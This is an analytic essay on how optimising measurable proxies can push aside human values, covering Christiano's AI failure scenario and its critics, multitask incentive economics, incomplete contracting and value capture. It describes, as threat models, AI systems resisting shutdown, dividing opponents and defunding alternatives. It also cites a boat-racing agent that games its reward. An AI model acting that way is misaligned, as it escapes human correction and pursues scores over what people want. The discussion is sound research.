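A bad target does lasting harm only if people can't abandon it. Clarke thought that Christiano had not fully explained why they couldn't, and suggested several reasons. A firm or government that gives up its AI systems falls behind rivals that keep theirs, and the people who profit from the systems lobby against regulation. When the figures look good, people find it hard even to agree that there is a problem. If AI replaces most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools will close, and eventually few people will have the skills to take the work back.

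Finally, the systems may resist being switched off, because that would lower their scores. Clarke expects this resistance to depend on how general the systems are. An AI police service that minimises complaints by the end of each day has no reason to run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut the funding for research into alternatives. Shah thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect the situation to become permanent.

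Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and tools, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars for more, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

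This case is good evidence that a people can lose control of their future through a series of individually sensible bargains, with no obvious moment to stop. It is weaker evidence about proxies. Guns did protect a tribe whose neighbours had them, so the chiefs weren't mistaking a measure for what they wanted. The British also had aims of their own, which makes them more like the power-seeking systems in Part II.

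Clarke's other main example, CompStat, does involve a measure. American police departments use this system to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Citing a podcast, Clarke says that in one year reported crime in New York was down by 80%, but officers put the fall at about 40%. If those figures are right, the measure exaggerated a real improvement. Clarke still thinks CompStat may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because police introduced other successful programmes at the same time, and because under-reporting and unjust targeting did serious harm. Testing this would require a comparison with similar cities that did not use CompStat.

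### Would capable AI still chase crude measures?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised Part I in 2021. He objected that so large a claim had very little evidence behind it, and he doubted that the AI systems in the story could exist. He took them to be narrow systems, each trained for one task on one measure. He argued that such a system would struggle to learn extortion, for example, because it might take months to see whether a particular scheme led to an arrest. To suppress every survey that might reveal the true crime rate, despite determined human opposition, an AI would need to reason roughly as broadly as people do. But an AI that general should also be easier to train on vague goals, just as a person can follow a loosely worded request.

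Christiano replied in the comments that he had never meant narrow systems. In his story, the AI understands the world well, but people proceed by trial and error because they don't understand how the systems work and can only choose among them by results. Ngo then added a note saying he no longer fully endorsed this part of his criticism.

Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about what an AI would learn from training. Developers can mostly train systems only on tasks that give results fairly soon, and must hope that the systems behave well on longer ones. Ngo thought that reducing reported crime over ten minutes had so little in common with reducing it over a year that a goal learned on the short task would not carry over to the long one. He thought an AI was more likely to learn a general habit of following instructions, which would not favour measurable goals. Christiano answered that the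 AI might equally well learn to do whatever its instructor would rate highly. Both habits would be rewarded in training, but they lead to different behaviour when something looks good to the instructor and isn't.

Ngo also argued that people can check a deployed AI much more carefully than they can score each of its attempts in training, and that an AI never trained on those checks would have no reason to game them. Christiano expected the gap to be smaller, partly because developers would keep looking for training methods that produced AIs that passed the later checks. He thought it was an open empirical question how far goals learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

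The underlying disagreement was about whether AI helps some goals more than others. Ngo said that someone could have written a similar warning centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano replied that physical power serves all long-term goals about equally, whereas automated reasoning may serve measurable ones better. If he is wrong, AI will help people pursue what they really want along with everything else. Shah had similarly written in 2019 that he somewhat expected people to solve the problem in Part I by default, by using AI to improve their own reasoning.

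### Competition without a mistaken measure

Ngo also doubted that anyone would be forced to use such systems. He argued that the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, that governments can punish firms that do serious harm, and that most public institutions respond only weakly to public pressure. Christiano answered that competition did not have to get fiercer, because organisations with easily measured goals are already more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources. Ngo thought this held only where success depends on people who look at the measure. He said a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that making money and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too.

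Scott Alexander had made a broader argument about competition in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. When competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who do so prosper and the others must copy them or disappear. This continues until nothing is left to sacrifice. In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Once they have multiplied to the limit of the food supply, rats that give up art to gather food crowd out the rest. He named several things that hold the process back, including spare resources and the ability to coordinate, but worried that technology would weaken them.

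Farming may be a real example of this. Clarke cites evidence, some of it disputed, that early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers. Farming spread anyway, because it supported larger populations that could displace their neighbours.

Better measurement would not solve the problem Alexander describes, because his rats could know exactly how much their art was worth and still have to give it up. The outcome depends on how much slack the competitors have. Ngo expected AI to create enough wealth for people to tolerate a great deal of inefficiency, while Alexander's rats were comfortable only until their population grew to the limit of the food supply.

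### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit was cautiously optimistic in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post. He suggested that human values might be built out of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case proxies could perhaps represent them. In 2025 he and several colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden takeover by AI. States, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less need to serve its voters.

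This goes further than Christiano, who was describing a failure of alignment. Clarke had mentioned in 2020 that he feared Part I could happen even if researchers solved alignment, but he left the possibility for another time. Christiano's later view, quoted in the comments under *What failure looks like*, was that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would be the main thing making the situation permanent. On his account, a society whose AI was trying to help could still change course, but Kulveit and his colleagues think the institutions around the AI might prevent that.

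Some critics reply that self-interest would prevent this, because people in power want to stay there and will avoid handing real control to machines. They argue that as long as AI systems do as they are told, some humans will keep most of the power. Defenders answer that the leaders who rise will be those who put their immediate political survival first and still feel powerful as they delegate more and more decisions. Even if the critics are right, the humans who keep power could be a very small group, and everyone else might lose as much influence as Kulveit and his colleagues fear.

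*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that people who worry about the far future sometimes give too little weight to economics, law and public choice theory, which studies how voters and officials pursue their own interests. It says that using these tools tends to make bad futures look less likely. It also accepts that liberal institutions may need radical changes to make room for AIs.

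Ngo has come closer to part of Christiano's argument. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he defines autonomy roughly as the ability of people and groups to survive and pursue their plans even when others act against them. He argues that the short-term gains from efficiency are easy to see and count, while the longer-term benefits of autonomy are hard to capture in economic frameworks. A town that closes its farms because imported food is cheaper can calculate what it saves every month, but it finds out what the farms were worth only if its suppliers turn hostile.

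Commenters objected that economists have accounted for social and political factors since the 1970s. One commenter under Ngo's post mentioned Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, who declined to invest in the AI company Anthropic for moral reasons and missed a return of more than 400 times his money. The commenter respected the decision but did not know whether it was right.

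## The economic argument from competing tasks

Economists have studied the same problem within a single job. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them, and must decide how much of the worker's pay should depend on those measurements. Economists' models suggest when rewarding what is measured destroys value, and how the employer can design the job to avoid the loss.

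*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) summarises the older theory of incentives, in which a worker has only one task. Paying for results makes the worker try harder, but it also makes their income depend on luck, and most people want compensation for that. The best bonus balances the two effects. This theory had trouble explaining why so many firms with good measures of output still pay fixed wages. Gibbons, who works on this theory himself, finds it embarrassing that a model with only one task also had no way to express Kerr's complaint about rewarding A while hoping for B.

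### One worker, two tasks

The standard answer comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a teacher who should teach both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when tests can measure only the basic skills. Their model works like this:

1. The school offers a salary plus a bonus that rises with the test results.
2. The teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task. The tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder to do, and complements if it makes the other easier.
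3. The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost them as much as it brings in. For basic skills, what it brings in includes the bonus.
4. The school predicts all this and picks the bonus that gives the most value after subtracting the teacher's costs, including the cost of bearing risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, in a footnote, that teachers do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Their argument depends on this assumption, because a bonus can draw effort away from higher-order thinking only if teachers were already putting some effort into teaching it.

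### A worked example

The numbers here illustrate the model in a simplified form and do not describe any real job. A worker gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of effort on either task, and a bonus of b for each unit on task 1. Efforts e₁ and e₂ together cost the worker

½(e₁² + e₂² + 2k·e₁·e₂).

The number k, between −1 and 1, links the tasks. They are substitutes if k is positive and complements if it is negative. The worker stops adding effort when the extra cost equals the extra reward:

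e₁ + k·e₂ = m + b

e₂ + k·e₁ = m

Solving these gives

e₁ = (m(1 − k) + b)/(1 − k²)

e₂ = (m(1 − k) − k·b)/(1 − k²).

Let m be 1, and let each unit of task 2 be worth v units of task 1. Total output, before subtracting the cost of effort, is e₁ + v·e₂.

| Tasks | Bonus | e₁ | e₂ | Output if v = 1 | Output if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
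| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5.00 | 9.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, a bonus of 0.5 halves the effort on task 2, which reduces unmeasured value whatever v is. Total output still rises if the two tasks are equally valuable, but falls if task 2 is worth three times as much. An employer who watches only task 1 sees it double in both cases. When the tasks are complements, effort on both rises, so no unmeasured value is lost.

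Each extra unit of task 1 displaces k units of task 2, which are worth v·k. Total output falls only when v·k is greater than 1. Since k is less than 1 here, this requires the neglected task to be worth more per unit of effort than the rewarded one. Someone who thinks test bonuses make schooling worse overall has to believe that teachers cut other lessons and that something like this is true of those lessons.

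### When the best bonus is none

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, applied to this example, is

b* = (1 − v·k)/(1 + rσ²(1 − k²)),

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring task 1. The formula subtracts the worker's costs from output, and counts their satisfaction in the work as a reduction in those costs.

If k is zero, only risk and measurement error reduce the best bonus, as in the older theory. If k is 0.5 and the measure is perfect, the best bonus is 0.5 when v is 1 and zero when v is 2. When v is 3, the formula gives −0.5, which is a fine for good results. Workers could avoid it by doing worse on purpose, so in practice the employer should pay no bonus. Measurement error can shrink the best bonus but can't change its sign. A school could therefore be right not to pay for results on a test of basic skills, even if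 the test were flawless.

In this argument, a teacher has a reason to keep teaching both reading and critical thinking only if work on one makes the other easier to teach. If the two are worth more to a pupil together than separately, a balanced education is more valuable, but the teacher may still drop one for the other.

In an extreme case, the worker cares only about the total hours, not how they are divided between tasks. Suppose a homeowner pays a builder extra for finishing on time but nothing extra for care or good advice. The builder then spends every hour on speed, because an hour spent on care earns less. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a careless job is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price, even if the builder is happy to take risks. Their builder will work up to some limit without a bonus and, having no preference between tasks, will divide the time as the homeowner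 asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can specify and check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that renovation contracts may also lack such rewards because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline. They give a similar explanation for why factories rarely pay by the piece, and point out that those that do often inspect quality carefully.

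### Changing the job instead of the bonus

An employer can also encourage unmeasured work by making neglect less rewarding. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss three ways to do this.

One remedy is to change who owns the assets. A driver who earns a commission on deliveries in the firm's van has little reason to look after it, and the firm may find it hard to measure the wear. The firm can pay a fixed wage, so that neglecting the van earns the driver nothing, or it can let the driver own the van. An owner-driver bears the cost of the wear and may become too cautious with the van, so the firm then needs to pay well for deliveries. The same reasoning could explain why McDonald's and Burger King franchisees gave up at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar.

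Employers can also restrict what else people do at work. Someone on commission loses money by making personal phone calls, so the employer can allow them, but an official on a fixed salary loses nothing, so the employer bans them. On this account, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. In the model, an employer may be right to ban a more valuable outside activity and allow a less valuable one, if people would spend far too long on the more valuable one.

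The third way is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement has no shared tasks. It gives one worker the easiest tasks to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. A school could have one teacher drill basic skills for a bonus while a colleague on a fixed salary teaches pupils to think. The bonus then can't draw effort away from the unmeasured work, because the teacher who earns it has only measured work to do.

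They admit that this last result caricatures how employers group tasks into jobs. A machinist, for example, can't be responsible only for speed while a colleague takes care of quality. The model of job design also rules out complements and assumes that measurement errors in different tasks are unrelated.

The model fits many familiar features of working life, but Holmstrom and Milgrom built it to explain some of them, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They also cite studies of electronics firms, where the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. That agrees with the model, though firms that differ in how easily they can measure sales may differ in other ways too. Field tests that change people's pay and then check how the unmeasured work changes are more informative.

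### The angle between a measure and what it stands for

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), the Harvard economist George Baker describes any performance measure by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is how far the measure depends on things outside the worker's control. Distortion is how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that raise value. A company's share price reflects nearly everything a manager does but also a great deal of luck, while a count of units produced is less affected by luck but leaves out more of what matters.

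Gibbons gives a simple version in which distortion is an angle. A worker can take two actions, a₁ and a₂. Value is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, apart from random noise. Draw one arrow from the origin to the point (f₁, f₂) and another to (g₁, g₂). The first shows the mix of actions that raises value fastest, and the second shows the mix that raises the measure fastest. If θ is the angle between them, the best bonus per unit of the measure is

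b* = (length of f ÷ length of g) × cos θ.

The ratio of lengths corrects for scale, so the bonus for each point should be small if a little effort moves the measure a long way without adding much value. The cosine falls from 1 when the arrows point the same way to 0 when they are at right angles, so an employer should pay less for a more distorted measure.

In this version the worker's cost is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so the actions don't compete, and the worker's only motive is pay. The best bonus therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of the net value the employer could get by rewarding value directly. If both actions are equally valuable but the measure registers only one, the angle is 45° and the employer gets half of that net value. At 60° the employer gets a quarter. These shortfalls are ideal losses, measured against rewarding value directly. The employer has no actual loss compared with paying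 no bonus, because without one this worker would do nothing.

When the angle between the measure and total value is more than 90°, paying for the measure makes things worse than before. Sears, the American retailer, used to pay its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for repairs they didn't need, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992 as California officials prepared to shut down its repair business in the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needed repair adds 1 to profits and 1 to total value, which includes value to customers, while a needless repair adds 1 to profits and subtracts 2 from total value. The angle is then about 108°. The bonus encourages both kinds of repair equally, so a bigger bonus destroys more value.

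Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up a persistent confusion by showing that a measure can correlate closely with value and still be a poor basis for bonuses. A division's earnings may track its company's share price because booms and recessions move both. But a manager whose bonus depends on earnings can raise them by cutting research that would have produced profits ten years later. The correlation came mostly from events that the manager doesn't control, so it is little help in predicting what the manager will do for a bonus. This may be one reason why measures that looked reliable become less so once people use them as targets.

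### Using judgement, and choosing the right people

Supervisors can see some valuable work that no contract could define. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, workers received piece rates, but about half of their pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of how cooperative, innovative and dependable they were. A court can't enforce a promise to reward cooperation, so the scheme depends on the firm valuing its reputation more than the money it would save by not paying the bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, find that better objective measures can make the working relationship more valuable to the firm, which reduces its temptation to break its word and lets it rely more on judgement.

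A newer proposal is to choose people who care about what is not measured. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, argue that investors who want both profits and social impact may do best with a manager who cares more about impact than they do. Profits are easier to measure, and such a manager can receive a large bonus for them without neglecting impact.

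If the worker in the worked example has a motive of 2 for the unmeasured task instead of 1, with k still at 0.5 and a bonus of 1, the worker puts 1.33 units of effort into each task. The same bonus led the original worker to abandon the unmeasured task. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, suggests that hiring chief executives who already want to meet environmental and social goals could explain why some firms that say they are committed to those goals hardly pay their chief executives for meeting them. The remedy requires firms to recognise such people, and it assumes that a large bonus doesn't change their motives.

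### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers also ask why anyone has to rely on partial measures. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but almost nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, thinking through unlikely cases is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

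Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the theorem about omitted attributes ending at their floor, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics. They give the example of a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It scored well by going round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. They think designers should expect gaps like this in any reward and plan for them, as people who write contracts do.

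They apply the lesson about competing tasks to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for letting other drivers merge. If the only reward for considerate driving is weak and unreliable, the designer may have to weaken the reward for speed as well, so that the car doesn't sacrifice consideration to arrive sooner.

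This advice needs more care with machines than with people. A fixed salary works for teachers because they have some motive to teach well anyway. In the worked example, a machine that responds only to its reward has an m of zero, so removing the bonus makes it stop working. With a bonus and k above zero, the formula for e₂ turns negative, which means the machine would undo some of task 2 if that made task 1 easier. Weakening the reward for speed helps only if something else, however unreliable, leads the car to drive considerately.

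Another remedy for an incomplete contract is to sell the firm to the agent, who then cares about everything that affects its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for a machine would be to give it people's true values, which is the original problem. They suggest a partial version, in which an AI that tags photographs for a social network is also rewarded for measures such as the network's size and penalised for bad publicity. These measures are still proxies, but they cover more of what the company cares about.

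### What the mover knows about the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the more important lesson comes from law. They borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over.

Now suppose someone hires a human mover and pays her by the box. Her contract doesn't mention the vase either, but she walks around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad name in the trade, so even a selfish mover has reasons to be careful. She would probably also feel guilty. Both sides can risk signing such an incomplete contract because they know that courts and customs will fill the gaps fairly predictably.

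It would not be enough to add a rule about vases to the robot's reward or to tell it to disturb as little as possible. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, most people would want the robot to hurry and let the vase break. They might not want this if the patients believe that the vase is sacred. The ability to tell these cases apart is usually called common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it more exactly as knowing what the community would punish or condemn, and they conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need machines that can draw on norms in this way.

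That requires the machine to predict whether people would condemn an action in its particular context, and to treat the condemnation as a reason not to act. Humans learn to do both early. By about the age of three, children understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another, and very young children object when someone breaks the rules of a game they have only just learned. Fines and gossip don't obviously work on a machine, so its designers would have to build in something that functions like guilt.

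Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018 mainly about systems that learned from a reward and little else. Language models trained on huge amounts of human writing have since become much better at the first ability, and most could predict what people would think of a mover who smashed a vase to save a few seconds. Better prediction doesn't guarantee the second ability, because a model may predict that people would object and still do whatever earns the higher score.

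## The argument that measures change what people value

Economists' models of incentives usually treat a worker's motives as fixed. In the worked example with two competing tasks, a bonus of 1 for the measured task reduces effort on the other to zero, but the worker returns to 0.67 units of effort on each once the employer drops the bonus. If working for the bonus also halves the worker's own motive for the unmeasured task, from 1 to 0.5, effort on that task stays at zero even after the bonus ends.

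Some philosophers and sociologists think such changes are the most serious harm that measures cause. A teacher who has come to think of education as test scores won't complain about losing music lessons, because to them nothing is missing. The loss can then go unnoticed even though nobody has cheated.

The loss is also harder to define. If true value is whatever the people concerned care about, and they no longer care about music, they lose nothing by their own standards when they cut it. Anyone who still calls this a loss needs a standard other than the values people have now.

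### Value capture

Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps were more important than art or friendship. They had a clear number for their steps and no comparable measure of art or friendship.

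He starts with a person or group that has rich values or is still working them out. In their surroundings they encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number. He says value capture happens when they adopt that version unaltered and it comes to dominate their decisions in some part of life.

Much everyday use of numbers doesn't meet this definition, because people still judge the number against their fuller values. Someone might aim for a daily step count because "get healthier" is too vague to act on, then drop the target if they don't feel any better after a few months. Someone who wants to campaign for immigration reform might prefer a highly ranked law school for the influence it brings, but accept a lower-ranked one that offers better training in activism.

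Capture can also occur without changing what people say they value. Nguyen describes an academic who still sincerely claims to care about truth and understanding, but judges each of their articles by its citations and its journal's rank. He calls this application capture. A survey of this academic's values would detect no change.

Capture does not require a reward either. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, its creators published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Prestige may have been reward enough, however, in which case some governments were responding to an ordinary incentive.

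### What people gain and what they give up

Nguyen thinks people have good reasons to want simple values. With a score, they can see how well they are doing, which can be a relief when most of what they care about is hard to judge. They can also compare themselves with others and explain their choices to strangers who don't share their tastes. Large groups can work together on a target such as a vaccination rate because everyone understands it the same way. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the extra motivation, and it seems to make them walk more.

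He is less sure how to describe the harm. In an earlier version of his paper, he argued that capture violates people's autonomy, but he abandoned that argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much even autonomous people rely on others for their values. He still thinks a better version of the argument might work. He now argues that values people have adjusted for themselves tend to suit them better.

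Nguyen's argument builds on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn which goals suit them by living with them for a while. Interest and enjoyment are signs that a goal suits someone, and boredom and dread are signs that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy. A climber captured by the scale would have felt the same misery but would not have used it to change the goal.

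This provides the missing standard. People can be worse off under a captured value because they are bored or exhausted, whether or not they still accept their old values. But Nguyen also says that captured people may be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessperson who cares only about money and loves the work. Nothing in how they feel would reveal a problem, so to show that they have lost something, Nguyen would have to show that they would have flourished more with other values, which is much harder to check.

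Nguyen doubts that choosing better measures would help, because a large institution needs numbers that mean the same thing to people with little shared background. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a poor one, so only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. Distant officials could manage acres much more easily, but they couldn't tell from the acreage how many people the land would feed.

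Even a measure that people choose together has this problem. Nguyen helped the humanities departments at his university agree to aim for 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creativity and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked those for years. He calls this value swamping. His remedy is to use shared targets where cooperation matters most, as with climate change, and to leave matters such as taste in music to individuals and small groups.

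Some philosophers of science would instead design measures around the values of the people they affect. Ohnesorge, in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that they have not shown that measuring something well leaves enough freedom for people's values to settle how to do it. If he is right, people may be able to tailor a measure only so far, even before an institution asks for a standard version.

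### Law schools under rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of how rankings in the magazine *US News & World Report* affected American law schools. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. The ranking formula depends mostly on new students' grades and admission test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. A school that spent its money on a local mission could therefore fall in the rankings, and a fall soon reduced donations and applications. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

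The economic argument can explain this without assuming that anyone's values changed. Nguyen grants that the administrators may have cared about their schools' missions as much as ever and felt they had no choice. Unmeasured value fell, but they could probably have said what was being lost.

He thinks the applicants' values did change. Before the rankings, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, which meant asking themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants after the rankings appeared, and most seemed to care about rank for its own sake. They assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

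This is suggestive, but employers also care about rank, so an applicant who mainly wants a good job has good reason to talk mostly about rank. People who discuss applications online may also be unusually competitive. Better evidence would come from applicants choosing between two schools with equal job prospects. If many picked the slightly higher-ranked school over one that was cheaper and suited them better, it would be difficult to explain their choice by employers' preferences.

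### Surrogation in experiments

Experimenters can control the rewards, which makes it easier to separate the effect of incentives from changes in how people think. Accounting researchers have run such experiments on surrogation, in which a manager might, for example, start to treat a customer survey score as customer satisfaction itself.

In two experiments reported in *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found that managers were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Choi and his colleagues attribute this to a common mental shortcut, answering an easier question in place of a hard one. "Did the score go up?" is easier to answer than "Are our customers satisfied?", but substituting one for the other is less tempting when several scores give different answers.

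Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. He asked 80 online workers to imagine that they managed a city's water treatment plant and had to choose one of nine cheaper treatments. All nine met the required standard, but some could leave the water less clean, which might harm people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half received 20% of what they saved. Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council wanted savings whatever the consultant's warnings, and the rest that it would take warnings into account. He treated a higher-numbered choice as more surrogation:

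| Council's attitude | Average choice, fixed pay | Average choice, share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Savings regardless of warnings | 4.85 | 7.20 |
| Willing to consider warnings | 4.26 | 6.76 |

Overall, the average choice was 6.98 for people who shared in the savings and 4.56 for those who didn't, a difference of about one standard deviation. The council's attitude made no clear difference. However, the people who chose high savings may have known that clean water mattered more. They earned more by choosing that way, so self-interest would explain the result even if they hadn't confused the measure with the goal.

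The 2012 experiments are more informative about this, because the effect persisted without the incentive and even when favouring the measure cost people money. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that managers surrogated when they were merely shown a measure, with no pay attached. It also supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the strategy apart, so surrogation looks more like inattention than a change of values. This is good evidence for something like application capture, but a brief experiment can't show whether years of working to a target change what someone cares about.

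Researchers have found other ways to reduce the effect besides using several measures. In a follow-up study that Akinyele describes, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less when they helped select the strategy, but that taking part in the discussion was not enough. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, found that people surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in writing. His results suggest that people first change their decisions to earn the reward and then come to believe that the measure matters more than it does, perhaps to avoid feeling inconsistent. If so, a bonus could lead to value capture even in someone who at first only wanted the money.

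### The day-care fine

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested whether the effects of an incentive can continue after it is removed. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents collected them late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres rose and eventually settled at nearly twice their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study. Lateness did not rise in the four centres that never had a fine.

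A popular explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher now felt that they were paying for a service. If so, a number replaced a richer value, consideration for the teacher, and removing the fine did not restore it.

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's values change. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to take their child. They could infer from the small fine that nothing worse would follow, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Both explanations predict the same pattern of lateness. The fine was also a price for bad behaviour, not a measure of good care, so the study is stronger evidence that incentives can have lasting effects than it is of value capture.

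### A forest that grew only timber

Institutions can also lose sight of what they don't measure. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage forests scientifically in the late eighteenth century. They wanted a steady income from timber, so they estimated how much wood each forest held. They then cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with rows of conifers of the same age, mostly Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. Local peasants lost grazing, food and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the officials' accounts.

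The first crop took about 80 years to mature and grew very well. Scott attributes this to the rich soil that the old forest had built up. The new forest did much less to replace that soil, and the second crop was often far poorer. He quotes one estimate of a 20% to 30% loss of production. Forests of a single species and age were also more vulnerable to pests and storms. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to restore some of what their predecessors had cleared away.

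Scott's account shows how a measure can rise for decades while people use up something it depends on. The peasants must have noticed their losses at once, but the officials were not looking for them. It is less clear whether the officials' values had narrowed. They had wanted timber revenue from the start, and even someone who loved the old forest might not have known what made its soil fertile. Scott was also writing about schemes that failed, so his book can't show how often simplification goes wrong.

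### Captured or revised?

People's values often change for good reasons. Someone may buy a step counter to lose weight and discover that they love long walks. A measure can also draw attention to something people had neglected. The Human Development Index, Nguyen's example of capture, began in 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by national income alone, and counts life expectancy and schooling as well as income. A government obsessed with its position on the index probably has a wider view of a good life than one obsessed with income, though its view is still narrow.

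Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in cases of value capture, but he finds it unclear what. A simplified measure by definition leaves out part of what people value, but people may still do better using it when their full values are too complicated to measure. Nguyen accepts that capture is a trade-off and sometimes worth it, so the two disagree less than it may seem. But Neth's model takes true value as given, so it can't be used to judge whether a change in someone's values is an improvement.

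Nguyen distinguishes the capture of values from their revision by whether people go on adjusting a value in the light of experience, not by whether they consented to it or where it came from. He learned to love jazz from a friend, adopting her values and then making them his own, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

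Researchers could look for changed values in people's behaviour by first removing the reward, because people who were only responding to it should go back to their old ways. Among those who don't, researchers could distinguish capture from revision by seeing what happens when the measure begins to serve people badly. A walker with sore knees who has only revised their values will rest or go swimming, even if the Fitbit doesn't count it, while a captured walker will keep walking. Similarly, a head teacher who still cares about reading will reconsider the practice papers if an unfamiliar test shows that the pupils read no better than before.

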